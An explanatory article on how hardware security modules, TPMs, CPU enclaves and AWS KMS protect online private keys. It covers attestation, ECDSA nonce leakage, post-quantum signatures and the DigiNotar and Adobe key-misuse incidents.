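# Protecting online cryptographic keys with hardware security modules, trusted platform modules and CPU enclaves

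## Private keys in daily use and the hardware that holds them

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of numbers, a public key that anyone may have and a private key that its owner keeps secret. The private key lets its holder sign and decrypt messages, so anyone who copies it can sign in the owner's name and decrypt the owner's messages. Signing combines a message with the private key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the public key. Decrypting recovers a message that somebody encrypted with the public key. Often that message is itself a key for encrypting files or traffic, and decrypting it is called unwrapping. The Digital Signature Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, requires owners to keep their private keys secret.

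Some private keys can stay in a safe nearly all the time. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, may take out its most important key a few times a year, in front of witnesses. Most keys have to be readily available. A web server signs with its key when a browser opens an encrypted connection. A login service signs a token for each user who enters a correct password, and other services then admit whoever presents the token. Software companies sign their updates so that customers' machines can reject forged ones, and the larger companies release updates all day. A server that restarts overnight has to unlock its encrypted disk with nobody there to type a passphrase. A server that runs an AI model from encrypted weights also has to decrypt them unattended. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model.

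Disk and model encryption usually has two layers. A data key encrypts the data, and a wrapping key, which encrypts only other keys, encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then be stored next to the data. The wrapping key is often symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, but guarding it poses the same problem as guarding a private key.

An online key is a private key that a running system can use at any moment without a person present, so anyone who takes over the system can probably use it too. Hardware can still stop the intruder from copying the key.

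### How keys leak from ordinary software

In the simplest arrangement, the private key is stored in a file. The server program loads the key into memory when it starts and uses it there, so anyone who can read the file or that memory can get the key. An intruder who controls the operating system can read both. Administrators can read nearly everything on the machine because their work requires it, and backups copy the file to less protected places. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, notes that attackers can also extract keys from the memory or flash storage of small embedded computers.

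Keys can also leak through crash dumps, a less obvious route. When a program fails, the operating system may save a snapshot of its memory, which can contain the key. *How a Chinese threat actor got a Microsoft signing key* (Nodar, 2023) quotes Microsoft's explanation of one such loss, in which a signing system crashed in April 2021 and a software fault left the key in a dump that should have had its secrets removed. Microsoft corrected this account in March 2024 in an update to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The episode is therefore evidence that Microsoft's investigators found the route credible, but it doesn't prove that the key leaked this way.

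Many private keys leak without an intruder, for example when a developer publishes a project folder with a key still in it. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) compared 945,560 different private keys with Google's record of website certificates. The keys had leaked since 2021 through public code on GitHub and public Docker images (ready-made software packages). A certificate contains the public key that belongs to the private one, so a match is exact. Of the 42,690 keys that matched, 2,622 still belonged to a valid certificate on 12 September 2025. Anyone who found such a key could impersonate the website or alter its traffic from the right position on the network. Revocation records listed only 80 certificates as withdrawn, with a compromised key as the stated reason for three of them. The researchers wrote to the owners, who included 19 governments,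 and had received 54 answers by October.

These figures count only keys that leaked in public. More than 95 per cent of the keys matched no web certificate, and some of those served remote logins or private networks, or came from tests and documentation. The figures can't be used to estimate how often intruders take keys from memory or backups. They do show how much of the problem is carelessness, which hardware prevents rather well because it leaves no key file to publish.

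The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for certificate authorities, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in steps to 47 days by March 2029. Shorter lifetimes make a stolen key useless sooner only if the owner generates a new key at renewal, and owners do not always do so. Ferry and colleagues found one key that had been used for 4,614 certificates over three years.

### The hardware security module

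A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs a fixed set of cryptographic operations with them. In a data centre it is usually a card inside a server or a flat box in a rack. Smith (2010), in *Hardware Security Modules*, describes it as a small computer attached to a larger host and says it is often slow, partly because a sealed casing traps heat.

A program on the host sends a request across the boundary formed by the device's casing, for instance to sign a certain hash (a short fingerprint of a message) with a certain key, and gets back the signature. Aumasson's *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* lists the usual operations as signing, decryption, symmetric encryption and computing message authentication codes, which are short tags that only holders of a shared key can produce. Programs commonly send these requests through PKCS#11,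 a standard interface in which each key has attributes, including one that controls export. When export is switched off, the key is non-extractable, which means the device will use it but will not export it in readable form.

The casing also has to withstand physical attacks such as drilling. Smith reports that specialists reject the word "tamper-proof" and speak instead of making attacks harder, making them visible afterwards, detecting them as they happen and reacting. The IBM 4758, an HSM he helped develop, had a resin shell that snapped drill bits, with a conductive mesh inside it. Circuits monitored the mesh for disturbance. When an alarm is triggered, a device like this erases its keys before the attacker can reach them. A false alarm also erases the keys, which can stop a business, and the detectors need a battery that eventually has to be replaced. Laboratories test and certify such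 protections, but only against attacks that someone has anticipated.

None of this protects the interface. Smith saw a good argument that software attacks are more serious than physical ones, since it is hard to tamper with a circuit board over the internet. Researchers at Cambridge found weaknesses in IBM's interface by sending legitimate requests in an order its designers had not foreseen. Smith's group at Dartmouth bypassed an HSM without tampering with it by taking over the software library that connects it to a host program.

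Some HSMs are not limited to a fixed set of operations, because they also accept modules of the customer's own code. Aumasson, whose company holds crypto assets for banks, recommends using such modules to move approval rules inside the HSM's boundary. But he has also run into bugs with them. On one device, deleting a directory caused a crash if the directory's name ended in a slash.

### The trusted platform module

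A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or a firmware or software equivalent, that holds keys for one machine and records what software the machine started. The security boundary is the edge of the chip, and the commands are fixed, as with an HSM. Programs can ask the TPM to create a key, sign or decrypt with one, add an entry to the record of started software, or sign that record for others to check. They can also ask it to seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that it can be decrypted only on a given machine or under given software. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, 2025) lists disk encryption among the main uses. The sealed disk key is stored on the disk, and the TPM releases it at start-up if the record is as expected.

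*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains that a TPM gets its measurements of the machine from another component, so its record is only as trustworthy as the first program that writes to it. Smith describes another weakness, which several groups exploited by adding a single wire to the motherboard and resetting the TPM while the rest of the machine kept running. The TPM then behaved as if the whole system had just restarted, and its empty record could be filled with false entries.

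### The enclave

An enclave is a region of the main processor's memory that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator should be able to read. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read any program, and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can read all of those machines. The processor shuts both out of the enclave, so they can neither inspect nor tamper with the computation inside it (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP extend this protection to a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

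An HSM or a TPM accepts a set of commands defined by its designers. An enclave runs whatever code its owner loads, and that code determines what outside programs can request. This flexibility is useful for some online keys. An enclave can check that an update has passed its tests before signing it, or decrypt a model's weights and run the model in the same protected memory. A standard HSM that receives a hash cannot check whether it belongs to a genuine update. But the processor does not prevent badly written enclave code from returning the private key to a caller, and the smaller, more rigid command set of an HSM or a TPM is easier to implement correctly.

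The enclave also shares a processor and memory with the software it needs protection from, so its secrets may leak through the timing or power consumption of the shared circuits. Flaws in the processor can also expose secrets. Allen and colleagues cite the ÆPIC Leak, in which the processor failed to clear part of an internal register and ordinary software could use the leftover data to extract secrets from running programs. *Automotive HSMs* argues that such an environment cannot serve alone as a root of trust, because it shares hardware and usually depends on start-up checks anchored elsewhere. A root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour has to be assumed because the other security checks depend on it. The paper mainly considers environments like ARM TrustZone, and its objection is weaker for server processors that have their own root of trust.

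### Attestation step by step

Attestation lets someone check that an enclave in a distant data centre is there before sending it a secret. The hardware signs a statement about what software it is running, which the sender can verify remotely. Birkholz and colleagues, who describe the general scheme for the internet's standards body, give the example of a manufacturer that wants its machine-learning model to run on customers' devices without the customers being able to inspect it.

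The device first measures its software. Code in read-only memory computes a hash of the next program to run, the bootloader, and stores the hash where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which may then measure an application. For an enclave, the processor typically hashes the code as it loads. Any change to a program gives a different hash.

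The hardware then signs the measurements with its attestation key, a private key that the manufacturer arranged for the device to hold. The signed statement should also include a fresh value, typically a random number that the remote party has just sent. Otherwise a compromised machine could replay a statement from before it was compromised.

The remote party, or a verification service working for it, then checks whether the signature comes from real hardware, using a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the public half of the attestation key. There may be a chain of certificates, each certifying the key that signed the one before it, and the chain has to end in a manufacturer's key that the verifier already trusts. The verifier also compares the measurements with a list of values it considers good.

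If everything matches, the manufacturer releases the secret, which in the example is either the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. The connection that carries the secret must end inside the attested environment, or the host could read it.

A successful attestation establishes which program is running, but not whether that program has faults. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write of a good state "for some value of 'good'". Nothing measures the first link, the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's assurance about it. The attestation key is the other weak point, because anyone who copies it can forge attestations and claim that any program on any machine is running inside genuine hardware. A verifier can limit the damage by accepting only particular devices known to be in a safe place, instead of every device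 the manufacturer has made.

### The one-time number in ECDSA

Attestation keys are online private keys too, and many of them sign with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), as do many web servers. Each ECDSA signature uses a second secret besides the private key, and anyone who learns that secret can calculate the private key.

The scheme has some public ingredients: a curve, a starting point G on the curve, and a large prime number n. All the arithmetic below is modulo n, which means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The private key is a number d between 1 and n − 1. To sign a message, the device first hashes it to a number z (the letter in NIST's standard is e). It then picks a new secret number k, multiplies the point G by k, and takes a number r from the horizontal coordinate of the result. Finally it computes

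s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. The signature is the pair (r, s).

Anyone who has the signed message knows r, s and z. That leaves two unknowns, k and d, in one equation, and the equation alone does not determine either. Once k is known there is only one unknown left. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = z + r·d. Subtracting z and dividing by r gives

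d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n.

An example with small numbers shows how an attacker who learns the one-time number can recover the private key. Suppose n = 13, the private key d = 5, the one-time number k = 3, r = 4 and z = 7. The inverse of 3 is 9, because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The signer computes 9 × (7 + 20) = 243, which leaves a remainder of 9, so s = 9. An attacker who knows k computes 9 × 3 − 7 = 20, multiplies by 10 (the inverse of 4) to get 200, and finds a remainder of 5, which is the private key. Real keys use numbers of about 77 digits, but the calculation is no harder for a computer.

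A single leaked k therefore permanently compromises the private key. Using the same k twice does too, because the two signatures then have the same r, and subtracting one signing equation from the other removes d and leaves k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n. *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (2026) derives this for DSA, an older scheme whose signing equation has the same form, and shows that two signatures are also enough to recover the key if each k is computed from the previous one by a known linear rule.

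An attacker may not need a whole k. According to *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), a study of leaks through power consumption, partial knowledge of k over many signatures is enough for lattice methods, which combine many incomplete clues into one solution. The paper also mentions that predictable one-time numbers exposed Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3.

Pornin warns that even a slight bias in the choice of k can make an attack possible, and that good randomness is hard to produce in small devices such as smartcards. He wrote the specification for a deterministic variant, which calculates k from the message hash and the private key, so signing needs no random numbers. A device can still leak k while computing with it, and NIST cautions that deterministic signing calls for particular care against side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) and deliberately induced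 errors. NIST also requires devices to destroy k after use and to protect any k prepared in advance as strictly as the private key.

An HSM or TPM that rejects every request to export a private key d can still leak it if the time it takes to sign depends on k, the secret number generated for each signature.

### Theft, misuse and four attackers

Key theft means that an attacker obtains a copy of the key. Key misuse means that an attacker gets the hardware to sign or decrypt without obtaining the key. A thief can sign anywhere and at any time without leaving a trace in the owner's logs, and the owner has to replace the key and persuade everyone who trusted the old one to stop. Misuse is easier to end because it lasts only as long as the attacker's access, and each request passes through a device or service that may log or limit it. It can still be as harmful as theft, because the signatures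 stay valid after the attacker loses access, and the attacker may have needed only one signature for a malicious update.

Aumasson notes that anyone who steals a caller's credentials can freely send requests to the HSM, because the device does not filter them. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo describe the same weakness in cloud services, where credentials turn up in build files and command histories. Their paper offers little evidence, but such credentials do leak. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials to several highly privileged cloud accounts. One remedy is to have the HSM itself require signatures from several approvers before it acts. Cloud key services add logs and quotas.

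How much a device helps depends on who is attacking. All three kinds of hardware defend against a remote intruder who has taken over a program or the operating system. Where they work, the intruder can misuse the key but can't steal it.

A host administrator already has the access an intruder must gain, as well as the backups. An HSM can have administrators separate from the host's, but someone must still be able to move the keys to a new device when the old one fails or its maker closes down. Smith asks what would stop an adversary from moving the keys the same way, a question with no purely technical answer. In theory, enclaves offer more protection against administrators, since they are designed to exclude whoever runs the machine, including a cloud provider's staff.

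HSM designers plan for an attacker with physical access, who can open the case, attach probes or remove the device, but enclave designers largely do not. Allen and colleagues explain that Intel's original enclaves had stronger memory protection, and that the current server designs gave up some of it to cover terabytes at low cost. The cloud provider therefore has to guard the building, which does little to reassure a customer who is worried about the provider itself.

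None of the three devices protects against a dishonest hardware vendor. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) says that a buyer has to trust that the design is correct, the firmware is secure, the device resists side channels and the supply chain is honest. It adds that a breach of one device may expose every key inside. Aumasson notes that some HSMs lack remote attestation, and asks how a cloud HSM customer can be sure that the device is not an emulator. Attestation itself depends on an honest vendor. Allen and colleagues point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, which other members of a network might admit without noticing. The manufacturer would not necessarily be able to read enclaves that are already running, but it would obtain any secret that the network shares with the fake one.

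## A cloud key service: what AWS KMS does with a key and what it cannot do

Companies that rent servers from a cloud provider can also rent the HSM. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this through its Key Management Service (KMS). Customers create keys in KMS and send it requests to encrypt, decrypt or sign, which HSMs in AWS's data centres carry out. Customers don't connect to these HSMs directly. In the security policy published with the device's certification, AWS (2024) reserves the device for its own use inside KMS.

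### One request from start to finish

Suppose a payroll program needs to encrypt a database password. It sends KMS an Encrypt request containing the password and the identifier of a KMS key, which KMS holds for the customer. The request travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. According to AWS's overview of the service, the TLS connection ends at a KMS host, a server that stands between the customers and the HSMs. The host identifies the caller and checks the customer's access rules, including a policy attached to the key.

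If the rules allow the request, the host fetches the key from storage, because the HSMs don't keep customers' keys between requests. The stored copy is encrypted, and only the HSMs hold the domain key that decrypts it. AWS calls a regional group of hosts, HSMs and operators a domain. All the HSMs in a domain share the same domain key, so the host can send the encrypted key and the password to any available HSM.

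AWS's *Encrypt* sets out what happens inside the HSM. The device decrypts the stored key (EKT) with the domain key (DK) and obtains a 256-bit root key (HBK). It then generates a random number N, derives a new encryption key K from HBK and N, and encrypts the password under K:

HBK = Decrypt(DK, EKT)

K = Derive(HBK, N)

ciphertext = Encrypt(K, context, password)

The context is an optional, non-secret label such as "payroll database". The caller has to supply exactly the same label to decrypt, so a program that picks up the wrong record gets an error. The host returns the ciphertext, and KMS records the use of the key in the customer's log. According to AWS, the root key stays readable in the HSM's memory for only a few milliseconds.

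A Decrypt request follows the same path, except that the result is secret. AWS's *Internal communication security* lists readable data keys and decrypted messages among what an HSM sends back to the host. The session between them encrypts this traffic, but the host has to decrypt it before sending the answer over TLS. The HSM's casing therefore protects the KMS key but not the data decrypted with it.

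### Operations, key types and gaps

A key's type determines which operations KMS will perform with it, and a customer who picks the wrong type has to delete the key and create a new one. The table combines the key types in AWS's *Key spec reference* with the default limits in AWS's *Request quotas*. Each limit applies to the total calls of that kind from one account in one region, and AWS can raise it on request. AWS's Chinese regions have somewhat different key types.

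| Key type | Operations | Default calls per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES-256 (symmetric) | Encrypt, decrypt, generate data keys | 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000, depending on region |
| HMAC (symmetric) | Compute and check message authentication codes | Shares the AES limit |
| RSA, 2,048 to 4,096 bits | Either sign and verify, or encrypt and decrypt | 1,000 |
| Curves P-256, P-384 and P-521 | Either sign and verify, or agree on a shared secret | 1,000 for all curves together |
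| Curves secp256k1 and Ed25519 | Sign and verify | Shares the curve limit |
| ML-DSA (post-quantum) | Sign and verify | 1,000 |

Customers who need an algorithm outside this list have to wait for AWS to add it. NIST added Ed25519, a fast signature scheme popular in blockchains and small devices, to its signature standard in February 2023, and AWS (2025) announced support for it on 7 November 2025. On secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, KMS still offers only ECDSA, although Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures since 2021. KMS does not support the BLS signatures that Ethereum's validators use.

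KMS can't run a customer's program on the data it decrypts. For example, it can't decrypt a list of salaries and return only the average. It also can't check the content of what it signs, because a Sign request, like a request to any standard HSM, may contain only a hash. The customer's policy can restrict who may sign and with which algorithm, but an intruder who has taken over a build server that is allowed to sign meets both conditions and gets a valid signature.

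AWS CloudHSM rents out HSMs that customers administer themselves. Programs usually reach them through PKCS#11, the standard HSM interface. A customer can also have KMS keep its keys in these HSMs, but such a key store handles at most 1,800 requests a second, and AWS will not raise that limit. Customers control the device's users but cannot add an approval rule to the device because, as Aumasson points out, cloud HSMs do not accept custom code.

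Some HSMs that companies buy and install themselves do accept custom code. Aumasson gives the example of a module that builds a blockchain transaction inside the device, so that the approval rules can depend on what the transaction does. Developers have to write such modules in C with the manufacturer's kit and keep them within a size limit, such as 8 MB. They also have to be careful with logging, since one module that logged a line for every message froze the HSM until someone switched the power off and on again.

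### Encrypting two terabytes with one data key

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB. One Encrypt call accepts at most 4,096 bytes, a limit that AWS attributes to the need for quick responses. Sending the whole model through KMS would therefore take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 488 million calls

488 million ÷ 10,000 per second ≈ 48,800 seconds, or about 13.6 hours.

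In Frankfurt or London, where the default limit is 20,000 calls a second, the job would take 6.8 hours. In Ireland, Oregon and northern Virginia, where the limit is 100,000, it would take about 81 minutes. During that time, the account's other programs could make no symmetric calls. Every server that loads the model would also have to send all of it back for decryption. Ten servers starting together would share the quota, and at the lowest limit they would need more than five days. With a 4,096-bit RSA key and the SHA-256 setting, each call covers only 446 bytes, so decrypting the model at 1,000 calls a second would take about 52 days.

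A data key replaces all of these calls with one. The customer's program calls GenerateDataKey, and KMS returns a new 256-bit key in two copies, one readable and one encrypted under the KMS key. The program encrypts the weights locally with the readable copy, erases that copy and stores the encrypted one beside the weights. A server that later needs the model sends the encrypted data key to KMS in a single Decrypt call, gets the readable key back and decrypts the weights itself. The weights never cross the network to an HSM, which avoids a network delay on every 4 KB.

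After that call, however, the data key is in the server's memory. An intruder who controls the operating system can copy the 32-byte key far more easily and discreetly than 2 TB of weights, and can then decrypt any copy of the encrypted model, including an old backup. Withdrawing the server's permission to use KMS doesn't help once the intruder has the key. The log is also less informative, because it shows only one decryption each time a server starts, not what the server did with the key. The customer could split the model into a thousand files, each with its own data key, and would need only a thousand calls. That limits the damage when a server needs only a few of the files, but a server that runs the whole model needs every key.

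### Releasing the data key to one enclave

AWS addresses the exposure of the data key by releasing it only to an enclave. A Nitro Enclave is a virtual machine that takes its processor cores and memory from a larger one, the parent instance. It has no permanent storage and no network connection of its own, only a local channel to the parent, and even an administrator of the parent cannot read its memory. AWS's hypervisor enforces this isolation and can itself access everything, whereas in other enclaves the processor blocks the hypervisor's access.

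The customer first builds the enclave's software image and notes the measurements of the image and its parts. In the steps AWS describes, the customer then adds these measurements to the KMS key's policy as a condition for decryption.

When the enclave starts, its program generates a key pair and requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. This signed statement includes the measurements and the program's public key. The program attaches the document to a Decrypt request for the encrypted data key, and the parent instance forwards the request because the enclave has no network. KMS verifies that the document came from a Nitro Enclave or AWS's virtual TPM and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS encrypts the data key under the public key in the document and returns only that ciphertext, leaving the response field for the readable key empty. The parent can't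 decrypt the ciphertext because the private key exists only inside the enclave.

An intruder on the parent instance may hold the same AWS credentials as the enclave and can send KMS the same encrypted data key, but the request fails without a matching attestation document.

Attested release depends on a correct key policy. If the customer doesn't write one, KMS creates a default policy that gives the account full access to the key, and AWS warns that this includes decryption. Anyone who may edit the policy can also remove the attestation condition, so attested release protects against the parent's administrators but not against the people who manage the key. The policy also needs new measurements for each new image, unless the customer makes it accept any image signed with a particular certificate. In that case, whoever controls the signing key can build an image that obtains the data key.

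*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, examines what an attacker who controls the parent instance's operating system could still do. Such an attacker can time the enclave's answers almost to the precision of the system clock. The enclave may also share a processor cache with its parent, which can leak patterns of memory use. AWS's design paper plays down this risk, but academic work has found such attacks practical in public clouds. Trail of Bits does not settle the question, and advises customers to write cryptographic code whose timing and memory access do not depend on secrets. A companion post recommends checking the kernel and the prebuilt programs that go into an image, since attestation will not reveal faults in them.

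Nitro Enclaves have no access to a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. A 2 TB model therefore needs a different setup that also includes attestation from the GPU.

### What customers take on trust

AWS says its own staff cannot view or export a readable KMS key. In slides for customers, AWS (2022) says that an HSM with keys loaded has no interface for people and accepts no software updates. To change the software, operators must first wipe the device, and several employees review the new code. Sensitive commands need signatures from more than one operator, which the HSM checks against its own list of operators and rules.

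A customer can't verify most of this from outside. Aumasson's question about emulators applies to KMS, since customers reach only the hosts in front of the HSMs. They depend on those hosts to apply the access rules correctly and to discard the decrypted secrets that pass through. They also depend on AWS to guard the domain key, which AWS's *Keys* says protects the root keys. Anyone who obtained it along with the stored copies could therefore decrypt the KMS keys of every customer in that domain.

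Some of the evidence is stronger than AWS's own assurances. Campagna, Cohen and colleagues, several of them AWS employees, produced a machine-checked proof that the protocol for managing domain keys is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof doesn't cover the code that checks a caller's permissions, or show that every HSM runs what AWS intended. For the Nitro system, AWS (2026) cites a new isolation component with a formally verified design and a 2023 architecture review by the security firm NCC Group, which AWS says supported all of its claims.

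Attested release does little to reduce this dependence on AWS, because AWS signs the attestation document, operates the service that checks it and runs the hypervisor that isolates the enclave. Attested release mainly protects customers from intruders and from their own administrators. A customer who distrusts AWS can keep the wrapping key in an HSM in its own data centre and have KMS call that device. The customer can then disconnect the device, but any data keys it decrypts for servers in AWS still end up in the memory of AWS's machines.

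### Backup, loss and moving to another vendor

A customer can't back up a key that KMS will not export, so AWS has to back it up. AWS's *Durability protection* describes spare HSMs that belong to the same domains but are kept offline in locked safes at several locations. Opening a safe takes a security officer and a KMS operator from separate teams. Customers can also create multi-Region keys, which KMS copies from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another.

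These backups protect against failures at AWS, but a customer can still destroy its own key. KMS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, and after that everything encrypted under it is lost. The mistake is easier to miss with public keys, because a program that downloaded the public half of an RSA key can keep encrypting files after KMS has deleted the private half. Nobody will be able to decrypt those files.

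Moving to another vendor is harder. With a symmetric key, KMS decrypts only ciphertext that KMS produced, so customers can't transfer ciphertext directly between KMS and their own systems, as AWS acknowledges. This is a small problem for the 2 TB model, because the customer asks KMS to decrypt the data key, then encrypts that key under the new vendor's wrapping key and leaves the encrypted weights unchanged. A company that encrypted millions of short records directly with KMS has to call KMS to decrypt each record.

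A signing key generated in KMS can't be moved out of it. To switch to another service, the owner has to create a new key there and persuade everyone who checks the signatures to accept the new public key. If the old public key is built into devices already sold, the owner needs the old private key to sign the update that replaces it, and has to keep the AWS account until the last device has installed that update.

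Customers can avoid some of this by generating a key themselves and importing it into KMS. They can then keep a copy to use with another vendor, and they need one as a backup because AWS does not back up imported keys in its offline HSMs. But they then have to protect a copy of the private key outside the HSM, which is the problem the HSM was supposed to solve.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. AWS estimates that a quantum attack would reduce the strength of AES-256 to 128 bits, which is still far too much to break by trying keys, so the encrypted weights in the example would remain safe. But someone who had recorded the TLS connection that carried the data key might be able to recover the key once such a computer existed. To protect against this, KMS supports a hybrid key exchange for TLS,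 which adds a post-quantum method to the usual one.

Signatures need new algorithms. KMS offers ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, in all three sizes. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on the security of hash functions. AWS's *Supported cryptographic algorithms* lists SLH-DSA as a preferred choice for signing software and firmware, but KMS has no key type for it. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA both produce much larger signatures than Ed25519.

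| Algorithm | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA | 32 to 64 | 7,856 to 49,856 |

An extra 3 KB matters in a login token that a browser sends with every request, or in a sensor with little memory, but hardly at all in a 50 MB software update.

LMS and XMSS are older hash-based schemes with smaller signatures than SLH-DSA, and the US National Security Agency recommends them for firmware. They are stateful, meaning the signer has to remember which parts of the private key it has already used. The simplest hash-based scheme shows why. For each bit of the message hash, the signer prepares two secret numbers and publishes their hashes. It reveals the first number to sign a 0 and the second to sign a 1. Suppose the message hash has only two bits. Signing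 01 reveals one number from each pair, which is harmless. If the signer then uses the same pairs to sign 10, all four numbers are public and anyone can sign 00 or 11.

LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this idea and combine many one-time keys under a single public key. With a million one-time keys, the device can sign a million times, as long as its counter never goes backwards. Restoring a backup sets the counter back, so if the owner backs up the key after 5,000 signatures and the HSM fails after 5,300, the replacement will start at number 5,001 and reuse 300 one-time keys. NIST therefore forbids devices to export these private keys. The owner has to divide the signatures among several HSMs in advance, and if one breaks, its unused signatures are lost.

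Stateful keys are also harder to use in a service like KMS, which sends each request to any free HSM. The HSMs would have to agree on the counter before every signature or use separate ranges of it. Aumasson, who has dealt with similar counters in his company's wallets, notes that HSMs have little storage and write to it slowly. KMS offers neither LMS nor XMSS.

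## Signing with keys the attacker never held: DigiNotar (2011) and Adobe (2012)

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government, and Adobe, the American maker of Acrobat and Photoshop, both kept their private keys in HSMs. Attackers still misused those keys on a scale that made the news.

### How the intruder reached DigiNotar's servers

*Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), reconstructs the DigiNotar case. They worked for Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that investigated the break-in first for DigiNotar and then for the government.

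DigiNotar's eight certificate servers and its HSMs stood in a room behind card-operated doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad. Their part of the network had no direct connection to the internet. On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. One of these servers held a password for a database server in the office network, and the firewall allowed connections between the two. By 1 July the intruder had reached the certificate servers and could operate them through a remote desktop. The intruder first tried to create false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

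### Why the HSM signed false certificates

To activate a key in DigiNotar's HSM, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN. This works well for a key that people use occasionally. A certificate authority, however, must regularly publish signed lists of the certificates it has revoked. DigiNotar's software produced many of these lists automatically, using the same keys that signed certificates, so those keys had to stay active. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found automatically generated lists on six of the eight servers.

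DigiNotar also required two people to approve each certificate. Staff recorded the approval in a database, an employee passed the request on, and the certificate server then signed it automatically. The HSM did not check the approval, so an intruder on the certificate server could skip it.

The HSM also could not distinguish a false certificate for google.com from a routine revocation list, because it received only their hashes, and both hashes look random.

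An intruder does not have to stay on the server, because stolen HSM credentials usually also work later from another machine that can reach the device (Unmitigated Risk blog post, *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*).

### One certificate and 300,000 addresses

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, 85 from one server and 446 from another. The certificates covered 53 names, including Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the British secret service.

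A single certificate, valid for every Google site, caused most of the known harm. From 4 to 29 August 2011, somebody used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by planting false entries in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Browsers that received the certificate checked its validity with DigiNotar's status server, which confirmed it 654,313 times to 298,140 different network addresses. Of these requests, 95 per cent came from Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several can share an address and some older browsers didn't run the check. The attacker could probably read victims' Gmail messages and capture their passwords, then use the mailboxes to reset passwords on other services.

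DigiNotar had discovered the break-in on 19 July, when a routine comparison of issued certificates with office records resumed after a fault. It revoked the false certificates it found and believed the matter closed by the end of the month, but it had missed the Google certificate. Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, which the logs did not record, and the only copy on the server was in a deleted file. The status server followed the standard of the time and did not reject serial numbers it had no record of.

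On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or the authorities. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

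### Why nobody could count the false certificates

The certificate software kept its logs on the servers it ran on, where the intruder had administrator rights and had deleted or altered records. Investigators recovered 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. On the server that issued government certificates, logging had stopped for eight hours during the night of 2 July. The HSMs could have provided an independent record, but they kept only short logs and lost them whenever they were switched off. The manufacturer advised customers to send the logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

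Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the true total could not be verified. They could not vouch for older certificates either, because the intruder might have issued copies with the same serial numbers and dates but a different public key. Nearly all of DigiNotar's certificates therefore had to be withdrawn, including those for government services.

The investigators cleared only the authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had taken over its server too, but DigiNotar said its smartcard had been in a vault the whole time. If so, the key was inactive and the HSM could not have signed anything with it. DigiNotar had no record of when the other authorities' cards had been in the HSM.

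### Adobe's build server

On 27 September 2012 Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) disclosed that two malicious tools carried valid Adobe signatures. One extracts password hashes from Windows, and the other appeared to be a malicious add-on for Microsoft's web server. The tools consisted of three files, signed on the evenings of 25 and 26 July.

According to Adobe's explanation, quoted at length in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012), the intruder first took over another Adobe machine and moved from there to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. The server needed access to the signing service for its normal work but had no other rights over Adobe's keys. The intruder used it to request the malicious signatures through the same protocol as for genuine software. Adobe admitted that the server's configuration did not meet the company's standards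 and that nobody had noticed this when the server was set up.

Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* quotes Adobe's own finding that the HSMs were in physically secure facilities and that nobody had extracted the key. Esler trusted Adobe's security team but added "you never know". Industry rules now require such hardware for code-signing keys, but Adobe was already using it when the malware was signed.

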